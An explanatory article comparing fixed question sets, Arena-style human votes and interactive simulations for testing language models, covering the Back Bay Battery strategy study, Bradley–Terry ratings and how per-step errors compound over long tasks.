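# Testing language models on decisions with delayed consequences: fixed questions, human votes and games

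## Three ways to test a language model's decisions

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to text. Developers also connect such models to tools, so that a model's output can run a command on a computer, send an email or move a piece in a game. Researchers compare models using standard tests, called benchmarks. Most benchmarks score one answer at a time, either by having a program check it against a key or by asking a person which of two answers they prefer. Much of the work that people now give to models instead involves a series of decisions, where earlier decisions affect later ones. A shop manager who spends the week's cash on Monday has fewer options on Friday, but a purchase that looks wasteful on Monday may keep the shop open. People disagree about how well tests of single answers can identify the models that decide well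 under such conditions, and the disagreement is mainly about what each kind of test lets an examiner observe.

A *fixed question set* is a list of questions written in advance, none of which depends on the model's earlier answers. In a *side-by-side vote*, a person chooses between two models' answers to the same prompt (the text that a user types in). An *interactive environment* is a game, simulation or other program that changes in response to each of the model's actions.

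### Fixed question sets

In a fixed-question test, the model receives a question and any material supplied with it, then returns an answer. A program compares the answer with a reference or, if the answer is code, runs it on test cases. The score is usually the share of questions the model answers correctly. Examples include MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GSM-8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

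Even papers that argue for other methods acknowledge the main strengths of fixed tests with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which argues for human votes, calls such tests the most prevalent method, partly because they are inexpensive and reproducible. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), which argues for interactive tests, says that a fixed input and a unique reference answer put all models under the same conditions. A laboratory doesn't have to recruit judges, and it can run the same questions on a new model a year later.

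Fixed questions can also test one skill separately from others that are normally used with it. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gives models 333 medical diagnosis tasks in two forms. In the single-turn form, the model receives the full intake record, including the patient's complaint, history, medications and allergies, and names a diagnosis. In the interactive form, it must first gather evidence through a conversation. DeepSeek's v4-pro and v4-flash scored 63.9% and 64.2% in the single-turn form, but only 29.4% and 18.0% in the interactive form. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 percentage points higher in the interactive form than in the single-turn form. The single-turn scores suggest that the DeepSeek models did poorly in conversation because they had trouble gathering evidence, not because they knew too little medicine. This isn't certain, because the two forms also present the information differently.

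Despite these strengths, fixed questions are vulnerable to contamination, the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data. Questions that stay the same for years tend to end up on the public internet, where developers collect training text, so a high score may reflect memorization.

### Side-by-side votes

The best-known collection of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 and that is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the rankings. The site uses no answer key or marking scheme. Chiang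 and colleagues chose comparison because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

Human voting covers a wider range of questions than any panel of examiners could write. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, who wrote in more than 100 languages about whatever they wanted. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard of 22 November, based on 9,241,799 votes.

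Comparisons are also more stable over time than absolute marks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of fixed model versions, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as people became harder to please. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

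To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a positive strength *s*, and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of the combined strength, *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). A rating *R* is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points customarily means ten times the strength. Written in ratings, the chance becomes:

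P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

When two models have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. On Arena's November leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. The 25-point gap makes the exponent −25/400, or −0.0625. Ten to that power is about 0.866, and 1/1.866 is about 0.54, so we would expect voters to prefer Gemini to Claude about 54 times in 100. *The Token Games* (2026), which ranks models by puzzle duels, uses the same formula and gives 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 50 points to every model would not change any prediction.

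The site first rated models with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits human players, whose skill changes over time. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a change of method because most models stay the same from one vote to the next. The new method uses all the votes at once, regardless of order. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

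A leaderboard built this way is open to manipulation. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies could test several private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score, and that the site showed some companies' models to voters far more often than others. Better rules could fix these faults in how one leaderboard is run, but they would not settle whether voters can judge an answer before its effects have happened.

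Votes can also cover more than a short reply. Conversations in the early Arena data averaged 1.3 turns, but in May 2026 the site began to count votes from chats already under way, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two models each carry out a complete analysis of data that users supplied, and 779 users cast 2,038 votes on the results. Arena does not use pairwise votes for models that act through tools over a whole session. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, assigns models to sessions at random and compares what happened, such as whether the user marked the task a success and how often the model's commands failed. Arena describes the design as a randomised controlled trial.

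### Interactive environments

In an interactive environment, the model receives a description of the *state*, the situation in which it must choose its next action. It names an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the new state. This repeats until the task ends or the model reaches a step limit. A complete sequence of actions is called a *run*. The *harness* is the software between the model and the program. It shows the model the state, stores the model's notes and passes its actions to the program. The examiner can score individual actions, the final result, or both.

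The advantage of games over fixed questions and human votes is that the model faces the consequences of its decisions. A model that overspends in round three has less money in round four, and the examiner can see how it responds.

Researchers began testing chat models with games of this sort early. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) adopted a proposal by David Schlangen, a co-author, to use "dialogue games" as measuring instruments. It introduced five games, including Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and the other has to guess it. A program acting as Game Master enforced the rules, and the scores covered both progress from turn to turn and success at the end. The researchers could also generate new puzzles that no model was likely to have seen in training. *MT-PingEval* (2026) continues this approach with collaborative games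 in which players hold private information.

Interactive tests have since become common, but they haven't replaced the older kind. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. The share with an interactive element rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026, while the share with a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting positions stayed near 95%. A benchmark can have both, because an interactive test can start from a fixed list of tasks. Wang's example, Asuka-Bench, has 50 set tasks in web development but lets the model revise its site after feedback from a browser. It is an interactive environment by the definitions used here, because what the model faces after the start of each task depends on what it has built.

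### A game of ten rounds

A small game shows why it matters who observes what. In each of its ten rounds, the player either harvests or plants. A harvest scores 2 points, plus 2 for every earlier planting. Planting scores nothing in that round.

A player who harvests every time earns 20 points. A player who plants four times and then harvests six times earns 10 points per harvest, or 60 in total. Planting five times first also gives 60, and no plan does better. Judged on immediate payoff, however, the first planting is a mistake, because it earns 0 points when a harvest would have earned 2.

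The state in this game consists of the round number and the number of plantings so far, because nothing else affects what the player can still earn. A run is a sequence of ten choices. The *value of a choice* is the average final result after making it, given how the rest of the run will be played. This game involves no chance, so the average is just a single result. The same choice can have a different value if the player plays the remaining rounds differently.

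| Who plays rounds 2 to 10 | Total after planting first | Total after harvesting first | Gain from planting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect player | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| A player who only harvests | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| A player who only plants | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The last column follows from two effects of planting first, which gives up the 2 points of a harvest now but adds 2 points to each later harvest. A perfect player can follow either opening with four plantings and five harvests, so the gain is 5 × 2 − 2 = 8. A player who only harvests after the opening does so nine times, so the gain is 9 × 2 − 2 = 16. The 10 and 18 points that come through later states are the *early-choice effect*, which is not visible at the end of round one.

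The good opening is worth twice as much to the poorer player because a perfect player who harvests in the first round starts planting in the second and makes up most of the loss, while the habitual harvester never does. For someone who would keep planting to the end, harvesting is the better first move. A grader who marks "plant" as correct has therefore assumed something about how the player will continue, and the value an experiment measures for an early move always depends on who plays the later rounds.

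### The claim under test

The complaint against tests of single answers combines three claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

One objection is that a score for a single answer may miss its later effects. A judge who compares the two opening moves by their results in round one will prefer the harvest, but a judge who knows the rules and thinks ahead will not. How often human voters think ahead needs to be measured. Votes on finished work, like those in *DSArena*, partly avoid this problem because the early steps have already affected the work that voters see.

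Fixed questions may also leave out the states that a model's own choices lead to. The planting game has 55 possible states at which a player must choose, and a single run passes through ten of them. An author could write a question for each of the 55, but not for every state in a business simulation or a long strategy game. There the author has to choose, and will probably choose situations that sensible play produces. A model that blunders early will spend the rest of its run in situations that no author thought to include, and small errors may grow there.

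The remaining claim is that some choices cannot be undone. After five harvests in a row, even perfect play brings the total to only 28, because the player cannot replay the lost rounds. In a fixed question set, a wrong answer to one question does not change the next. The model loses one mark, whether the same error in practice would have wasted an afternoon or ruined the whole project.

A fixed question can test reasoning about long-term consequences. For example, an examiner can give a model the rules of the planting game, ask for the best first move and mark "plant" as the correct answer. A model that does the sums will get it right. But the answer doesn't show what the same model would do in round four of its own game, when three plantings have raised a harvest to 8 points and a fourth is still the better move, though it again scores nothing. A model that can explain the plan may also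 carry it out, but the examiner has to let it play to find out.

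## A business simulation compared with exam scores and human votes

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models run a fictional battery company for eight simulated years, then compared the results with scores on a science exam and ratings from human votes. Until early 2025, models that did better on the exam and in the votes also tended to run the company better. Several later models scored higher on the exam but ran the company worse than their predecessors and the average business student did. Allen and McDonald conclude that progress on other tests no longer reliably predicts skill in strategy. That conclusion depends a good deal on how they scored the game, and changing one rule put one of the newest models first.

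### Business plans judged in a single reading

Most earlier studies of AI and business strategy asked people to rate one piece of writing. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up accelerator, which gives new companies money and advice. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, received each plan's description of the problem to be solved and wrote the rest. Then 250 evaluators with investment experience each read all ten plans, randomly seeing either the entrepreneur's version or the model's. On average they rated the model's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher, a small difference, and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The model's versions got higher ratings only for the five plans the accelerator had rejected, not the five it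 had accepted.

The same researchers also had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the investors on the panel (0 would mean the scores were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together). Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, used several language models to rank two sets of 60 proposed businesses. Single evaluations were often inconsistent or biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

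Nobody in these studies carried out the plans, so the researchers could not find out whether a plan that evaluators admired would have failed, and the models never had to respond when something went wrong. Allen and McDonald object that such tasks leave out much of what makes a decision strategic, including commitments that are hard to reverse and feedback that arrives late. They also cite a 2023 field experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On one difficult business case, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet their write-ups received higher marks for quality.

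A one-shot test can be scored against a real outcome. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 live crowdfunding projects that had launched after the models' training data ended, so nobody could yet know how much money each would raise. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the models compared the projects in pairs, and AI forecasts beat those of the human participants, who included 346 managers and three investors. Scoring this way doesn't depend on judges' opinions, but the forecasters still make no choices that change what happens next.

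### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a simulation by Clayton Christensen and Willy Shih that many business schools use in courses on strategy and innovation. The player manages a battery maker for eight yearly rounds. At the start, 80% of revenue comes from absorbed glass mat batteries, an established product, and 20% from supercapacitors, a new technology that few customers want yet. The company sells to three markets: cars, warehouse equipment and backup power supplies.

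Each year the player enters a sales forecast, a price, and research spending on five aspects of performance for each of two technologies, or 14 numbers in all. Research spending cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a forecast of $150 million allows at most $4.5 million. Players could inflate the forecast to get more research money, but the company dismisses them, ending the run, if unit sales are 50% below forecast in a single year or more than 20% below forecast for more than three years. Three years of losses in a row also end the run.

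The simulation has no randomness, so the same decisions always produce the same results, but a new player doesn't know its rules. Around year 4, cheaper foreign products cut into sales of the established batteries. The manager can limit the decline by cutting prices and production costs but cannot prevent it. Supercapacitors need several years of research focused on the few areas where they fall short of what customers want, such as how much energy they store. A single year of spending almost never pays off, but sales can grow very quickly once performance crosses a threshold.

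Allen and McDonald describe two paths through the game that diverge from the first budget. On one, the manager spends nearly all the research money on cutting the cost of making the established batteries. Profit margins improve, and nothing in the first few annual reports looks like a mistake. The lower costs also help in the downturn. But the supercapacitors have hardly improved since year 1, and a manager who turns to them in year 5 has only four rounds left for work that takes several years. Because sales are falling, an honest forecast also allows less research than before. The company finishes with a large total profit but is typically weaker than when the manager took over.

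On the other path, the manager also spends on cheaper production but sets aside a modest sum for supercapacitors from the start. The supercapacitor spending lowers the first year's profit and brings in almost nothing at first. The manager keeps funding the same few improvements, which are close to paying off when the downturn comes, and the established batteries still earn enough to pay for the remaining work. If the timing is right, supercapacitor sales grow quickly as the older business shrinks, and this path usually gives the best overall results.

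As with the first planting in the ten-round game, the value of the first-year research money depends on the manager's later decisions. It is worth a great deal if the manager keeps funding the same work, but very little if they stop after a year or spread the money over all five aspects. Spending heavily on supercapacitors from the start also fails, because profits from the established batteries have to fund the research.

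### How the models took the test

Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary models and 13 open models that anyone can download. Their software gave each model the year's sales figures, customer preferences, research results and market news. The model returned its 14 numbers with a written explanation, and had up to three more attempts if the numbers were in the wrong format or exceeded the budget. Most of the dated runs took place in August 2025. In December the researchers added GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.

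Teachers have written about Back Bay Battery online, so a model's training data might have included how to win. The researchers therefore rewrote the briefing and replaced the identifying names, calling the company "EnergyCo" and supercapacitors "Quantum Storage Cells". To test the changes, they asked six models to explain the Back Bay Battery simulation and how to win it, and four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials. When asked the same about the EnergyCo simulation, four models described a made-up game and two replied that they were unfamiliar with it. This confirms that the new name alone doesn't prompt the models to produce the solution. It is weaker evidence that a model couldn't recognise the case from the full briefing, which describes two technologies and three markets. But recalling the teaching materials would have favoured investing in supercapacitors,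 so memory is unlikely to explain the later models' poor results.

The composite score has three parts: total profit over the run, total revenue, and supercapacitor revenue in the final year. To avoid counting the last of these twice, Allen and McDonald subtract it from total revenue. They then put each part on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst run in the data and 1 is the best, and take the average:

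scaled result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

composite score = (scaled profit + scaled revenue + scaled final supercapacitor revenue) / 3

The human baseline comes from the first complete runs of 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university. The students played between 2018 and 2025, under the same difficulty settings as the models, and typically spent one to two hours on the game. On average, they earned a total profit of $62 million on revenue of about $1.3 billion.

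### Results, and the comparison with exams and votes

The oldest models, especially GPT-3.5, did far worse than the students. Scores then rose from one generation to the next. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average, although their developers had presented them as more capable. The open models generally scored much lower than the proprietary ones, and their results levelled off without clearly declining.

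Of the three parts of the score, the stronger models (GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did well on profit but had very low total revenue and very low supercapacitor revenue at the end. This was partly because they tended to lose the job earlier, which cut short their sales. Their written explanations suggest another reason. In one run, GPT-5 proposed to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC is the disguised name for supercapacitors). But long lead times are the reason to start early in this game, since the money has to be spent years before it brings in sales.

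Allen and McDonald then plotted each model's composite score against its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a fixed set of doctoral-level science questions. From GPT-3.5 up to o4-mini, models with higher accuracy also ran the company better. From o3-mini to GPT-5, models with higher accuracy tended to run it worse. A second plot used ratings from LMArena, the voting site now called Arena. The composite score first rose with the rating, then levelled off or fell among the latest models. A buyer who chose a model by either ranking in late 2025 might therefore have picked a worse manager for this company than an older, lower-ranked model would have been.

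The rising stretch of these plots is less surprising than the falling one, because the early models were weaker at nearly everything. The falling stretch depends on a few models, several of them from OpenAI, and release dates don't fully explain it. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the student average. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best performers, came out a month after both. The split seems to be between lighter and heavier models at least as much as between earlier and later ones.

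GPQA Diamond and LMArena also differ from Back Bay Battery in both subject and format. GPQA Diamond is a fixed set of science questions, and LMArena voters judged chat in general, not choices between research budgets. The poor match might therefore come entirely from the difference in subject rather than from the sequence of decisions.

A fixed test on business would be a closer comparison. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, built one from 238 business school cases. A model reads a case and answers a question about it, and a second model marks the answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. OpenAI's models improved by about 23 percentage points over two years. GPT-5.4 met 87.2% of the criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4%. Allen and McDonald tested neither model, so we can't tell whether scores on business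 cases would have matched results in the battery game any better than science scores did.

An examiner also may not need all eight years to find the bias, because a model's failure to fund supercapacitors would be visible in its first budget. An examiner could give every model the same year-1 figures, ask for a budget and check whether it funds the new technology. Allen and McDonald score only complete runs, so they can't separate the effect of a poor first budget from that of poor responses to later events. A full run does, however, show how each model performs in the downturn.

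### What the score rewards

The standard prompt asked for the coming year's decisions but stated no objective. Allen and McDonald describe neglecting supercapacitors as a viable route to high profit, so a model that treated profit as the goal could do well at it that way. Supercapacitor revenue in the final year is a proxy for the company's prospects after the game ends. A good manager would care about those prospects, but a model that pursues the wrong goal can lose points even if it plans well for that goal.

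The researchers tested this explanation by rerunning the models with a prompt that told them to maximise revenue from the emerging technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than before, but still worse than the lighter models had done under the standard prompt, so a misunderstood goal is probably not the whole explanation. The new prompt badly hurt lighter models such as o3-mini, which spent too much on supercapacitors, made losses and lost the job much earlier. Average scores were lower, but they rose roughly in line with release date instead of declining among newer models. Allen and McDonald suggest that newer models follow instructions more literally, which could be a handicap when the instructions leave the goal open.

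The second prompt also mistakenly asked for the highest revenue "by the end of year 10", although the game lasts eight years. A model that planned for ten years might have timed its research to pay off after the game ended. A cleaner test would give the models the three measures and their weights, then check whether the models' ranking changed, but the researchers report no such run.

The weights matter because two of the three parts mostly reward growth. Across the models' runs, final supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue and 0.20 with total profit. A cautious manager therefore tends to do badly on both revenue parts. Suppose a cautious run scores 0.9 for profit, 0.2 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, while a balanced run scores 0.5 on all three. With equal weights, the balanced run wins by 0.50 to 0.40. If profit counts for half and the other two for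 a quarter each, the cautious run wins by 0.525 to 0.50. Neither set of weights is the correct one, and Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to this choice. They advise readers to look at the three separate results alongside it.

Each part of the composite score is scaled by the best and worst runs, so a new run can change how much each part counts in ranking the others. If a new run earned twice the previous record for supercapacitor revenue, the gaps between the other runs on that measure would shrink by about half, and profit would count for more in ranking them. Composite scores from two sets of runs can be compared only if both use the same best and worst results. The dollar amounts don't depend on other runs, and they also show the later models earning high profits but little from supercapacitors.

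Allen and McDonald also ran the proprietary models in the game's basic mode, which removes dismissal. GPT-5 and o3 again earned high profits and little supercapacitor revenue, so early dismissal doesn't explain their neglect of the new technology. But GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, now ranked first, and o3-mini dropped noticeably. The researchers explain in an endnote that o3-mini's success in the main test often came from cautious pricing, which made dismissal less likely. In many runs it invested very little in supercapacitors but finished with about $50 million in revenue from them. Its top score in the main ranking was therefore partly a result of avoiding dismissal, and is weak evidence that it had a better sense of when to invest.

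The students are a rough standard of comparison. They played outside class without supervision, and the researchers can't rule out that some in the later years used AI despite instructions not to. Revenue was somewhat higher in the 2018 and 2020 groups, but the comparison with the models is nearly the same whichever years one uses. More importantly, the students were taking a course on innovation that covered the decline of established businesses and the rise of new technologies, so they had good reason to suspect that the supercapacitors would matter. The models got only the disguised briefing.

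Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde raise a related objection that simulations in general test performance against known payoffs and can't test foresight about truly uncertain outcomes. Christensen is best known for the theory that successful companies fail by neglecting new technologies that look unprofitable at first, and the simulation he helped design follows this pattern. But many real technologies with long lead times and few customers never take off, and a manager who declined to fund them would often be right. The game does give a careful player signs that the established batteries are heading for decline, but a low score may still partly reflect reasonable doubt that the new product will succeed.

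### Replies and newer models

Other researchers have commented on the study without repeating it. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to the study's journal issue, treats the result as a real decline in the leading models' ability to manage uncertainty. It also notes that the simulation has no live rivals, office politics or ethical questions, and that the models don't have to find information for themselves. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, call existing tests of this kind largely single-agent or too simple. In their own test, models divide a company's money after hearing conflicting advice from four executives. One recurring fault was that models defaulted to caution when the situation was ambiguous. That resembles the battery result, but they tested five mostly small or older models, once per scenario.

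There appear to be no published Back Bay Battery results for models released in 2026. The researchers' results page, *BBB Benchmark*, still describes a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models", which refers to models from 2025. Reports of this finding should give that date, because a bias that appeared within a few months could disappear as quickly.

A different simulation, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), gives some reason to expect newer models to behave differently. Models ran a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and were scored on the cash they held at the end. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million in their best runs, and a simple program that followed fixed rules beat every model. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early to preserve cash, much as the 2025 models had protected the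 battery company's profits. Its successor, Opus 4.8, explored more widely at first and ended with more money in its best run. Because cash was the only measure of success, the result doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would give up some of this year's profit for a product that sells in year 8.

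## How errors add up over a long task

A model can do badly at the battery company because it chooses a poor plan, misreads the market or carries out a good plan carelessly, and its final score doesn't separate these causes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested mainly how well models carry out a plan. They gave models a very easy task with all the information and instructions it required, then counted the steps each model completed before its first mistake. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake.

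### A task that needs no planning

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn (one message and one reply), the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "apple" is worth 40 and "chair" is worth −15, the correct replies are 40 and then 25. The task requires no planning, because the researchers choose every word, and no prior knowledge of the words, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

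*Per-step accuracy* here is the share of replies that change the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. A model that replies 41 and then 26 has made one error, not two. Sinha and colleagues also tracked the share of runs with no errors so far, and defined a model's horizon as the step at which this share first drops below 50%.

The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. The models had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, so testing only that step would have shown little difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate much longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50%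 accuracy within 15 turns.

### From per-step accuracy to length

The simplest model of a long task makes three assumptions: per-step accuracy *p* stays the same throughout, an error on one step doesn't affect the chance of an error on another, and any error ruins the run. The chance of completing two steps is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of completing *n* steps is:

P(success) = p<sup>n</sup>

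To find the length at which a model has an even chance of success, we set this to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693.

| Per-step accuracy | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
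| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

When accuracy is high, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that number. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions, an improvement from 990 correct answers to 999 looks minor. If each question resembles one step of a longer job, though, the model now has an even chance of completing a job ten times as long. An improvement from 500 to 600 looks far bigger, but it extends that length only from 1 step to about 1.4. Sinha and colleagues argue that scores on short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

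A small fixed test may not distinguish a model with 99% accuracy from one with 99.9%. On 100 questions, the first has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 90% chance. They could easily tie, even though the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

In the dictionary task, the better models also became less accurate during the run. A model with constant accuracy would have to get more than 4% of its steps wrong to fall below an even chance by turn 15, and these models made far fewer errors than that on the first turn. Measurements for individual turns confirm the decline.

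### Why accuracy falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline. One is that the conversation gets longer, and models often handle long inputs less well. The other is that the conversation fills up with the model's own mistakes. Language models learn partly by predicting how a text is likely to continue, so a record full of wrong totals may make the model more likely to produce another.

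To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier reply was correct, which suggests that length alone does some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. Making a model larger therefore reduced the harm from length but not the harm from earlier mistakes.

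Reasoning before answering removed this second problem. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their working before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of earlier errors, even when every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because training had rewarded these models for correct answers, not for likely continuations. Another possible reason is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier conversation also helped models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

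Models could also do more in one reply when they reasoned first. The researchers searched for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. Among models that reasoned first, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude Sonnet 4's to about 99.95%. Few fixed tests have enough questions to detect that difference, even though GPT-5 can handle a list five times as long.

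These models date from 2025, but their age matters less than the limits of the task. People don't need a language model to add up a list, and a model can split a sum into parts and do them in any order. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used a task in which the order does matter. At each step, the model multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Zhao made 100 chains of 48 steps, and a short version of each with only the first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop in a similar test with 48 and 96 steps.

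Reasoning first therefore doesn't keep per-step accuracy constant as tasks get longer. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). When Zhao asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task. A developer could likewise divide a long job into shorter ones, but would need a way to check each intermediate result.

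### When a model can repair its errors

The simple model also assumes that an error ruins the run. That holds for an unbroken chain of sums, but a programmer who introduces a bug can often find and fix it. Suppose instead that a run is always either on course or off course. At each step on course, the model goes wrong with probability *e*. At each step off course, it gets back with probability *r*, the rate of recovery. After many steps, the share of time off course, *x*, settles at the level where departures and returns balance:

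(1 − x) × e = x × r, so x = e / (e + r)

Suppose two models each make errors on 1% of steps while they are on course. The first has a 50% chance of repairing an error at each step, so it takes an average of 2 steps to recover, and *x* is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. The second has a 5% chance, so it takes an average of 20 steps, and *x* is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%.

Because the result depends only on the ratio of errors to repairs, a more accurate model may do no better over a long run. A model that errs on 0.1% of steps but has only a 0.5% chance per step of repairing an error also spends about 17% of its time off course. A fixed question set that starts each question from a sound position would rank this model well above one with a 1% error rate and a 50% chance of repair. In a long job that allows repairs, the lower-ranked model would usually be the better choice. If the job requires a flawless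 run, the model with fewer errors is the better choice, because repairs come too late.

Real tasks are less regular than this. The experiment with artificial errors suggests that a model may make more errors after a first one, which would lower the chance of recovery. Steps also differ in importance. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that a few pivotal points determine how reliable a chain of written reasoning is. When they measured a model's uncertainty at only a few such points, instead of averaging it over the whole chain, they could predict correct answers better, by up to 6 percentage points. A model with a low average error rate may therefore be unreliable if its errors fall on the most important steps.

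Newer models can also be better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model. The newer model was noticeably better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating an action that had already failed. This comparison was based on reading about 60 transcripts and did not measure *r*, which requires restarting runs after an error.

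### Accuracy in situations an expert would reach

Researchers in robotics met a similar problem when they trained programs to copy experts. In the simplest form of *imitation learning*, a program learns from recordings of an expert, such as a driver, to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its accuracy on those recordings may be very high. But an expert driver rarely drifts off the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back on. One small error can therefore take the program into states that its training didn't cover.

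Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose each step can earn at most one point, a run has *H* steps, and the learner chooses differently from the expert on a share *ε* of the expert's states. The chance that the learner departs from the expert's path at some point in the run is at most *εH*. A departure can cost at most *H* points, so the average loss is at most:

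εH × H = εH<sup>2</sup>

If the learner never recovers, the loss grows at about this rate. With an error rate of 0.1%, it loses about 5 points on average over 100 steps and about 19 over 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, while accuracy on the expert's states stays at 99.9%. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that Ross and Bagnell used an example with three states to prove that no better guarantee is possible in general.

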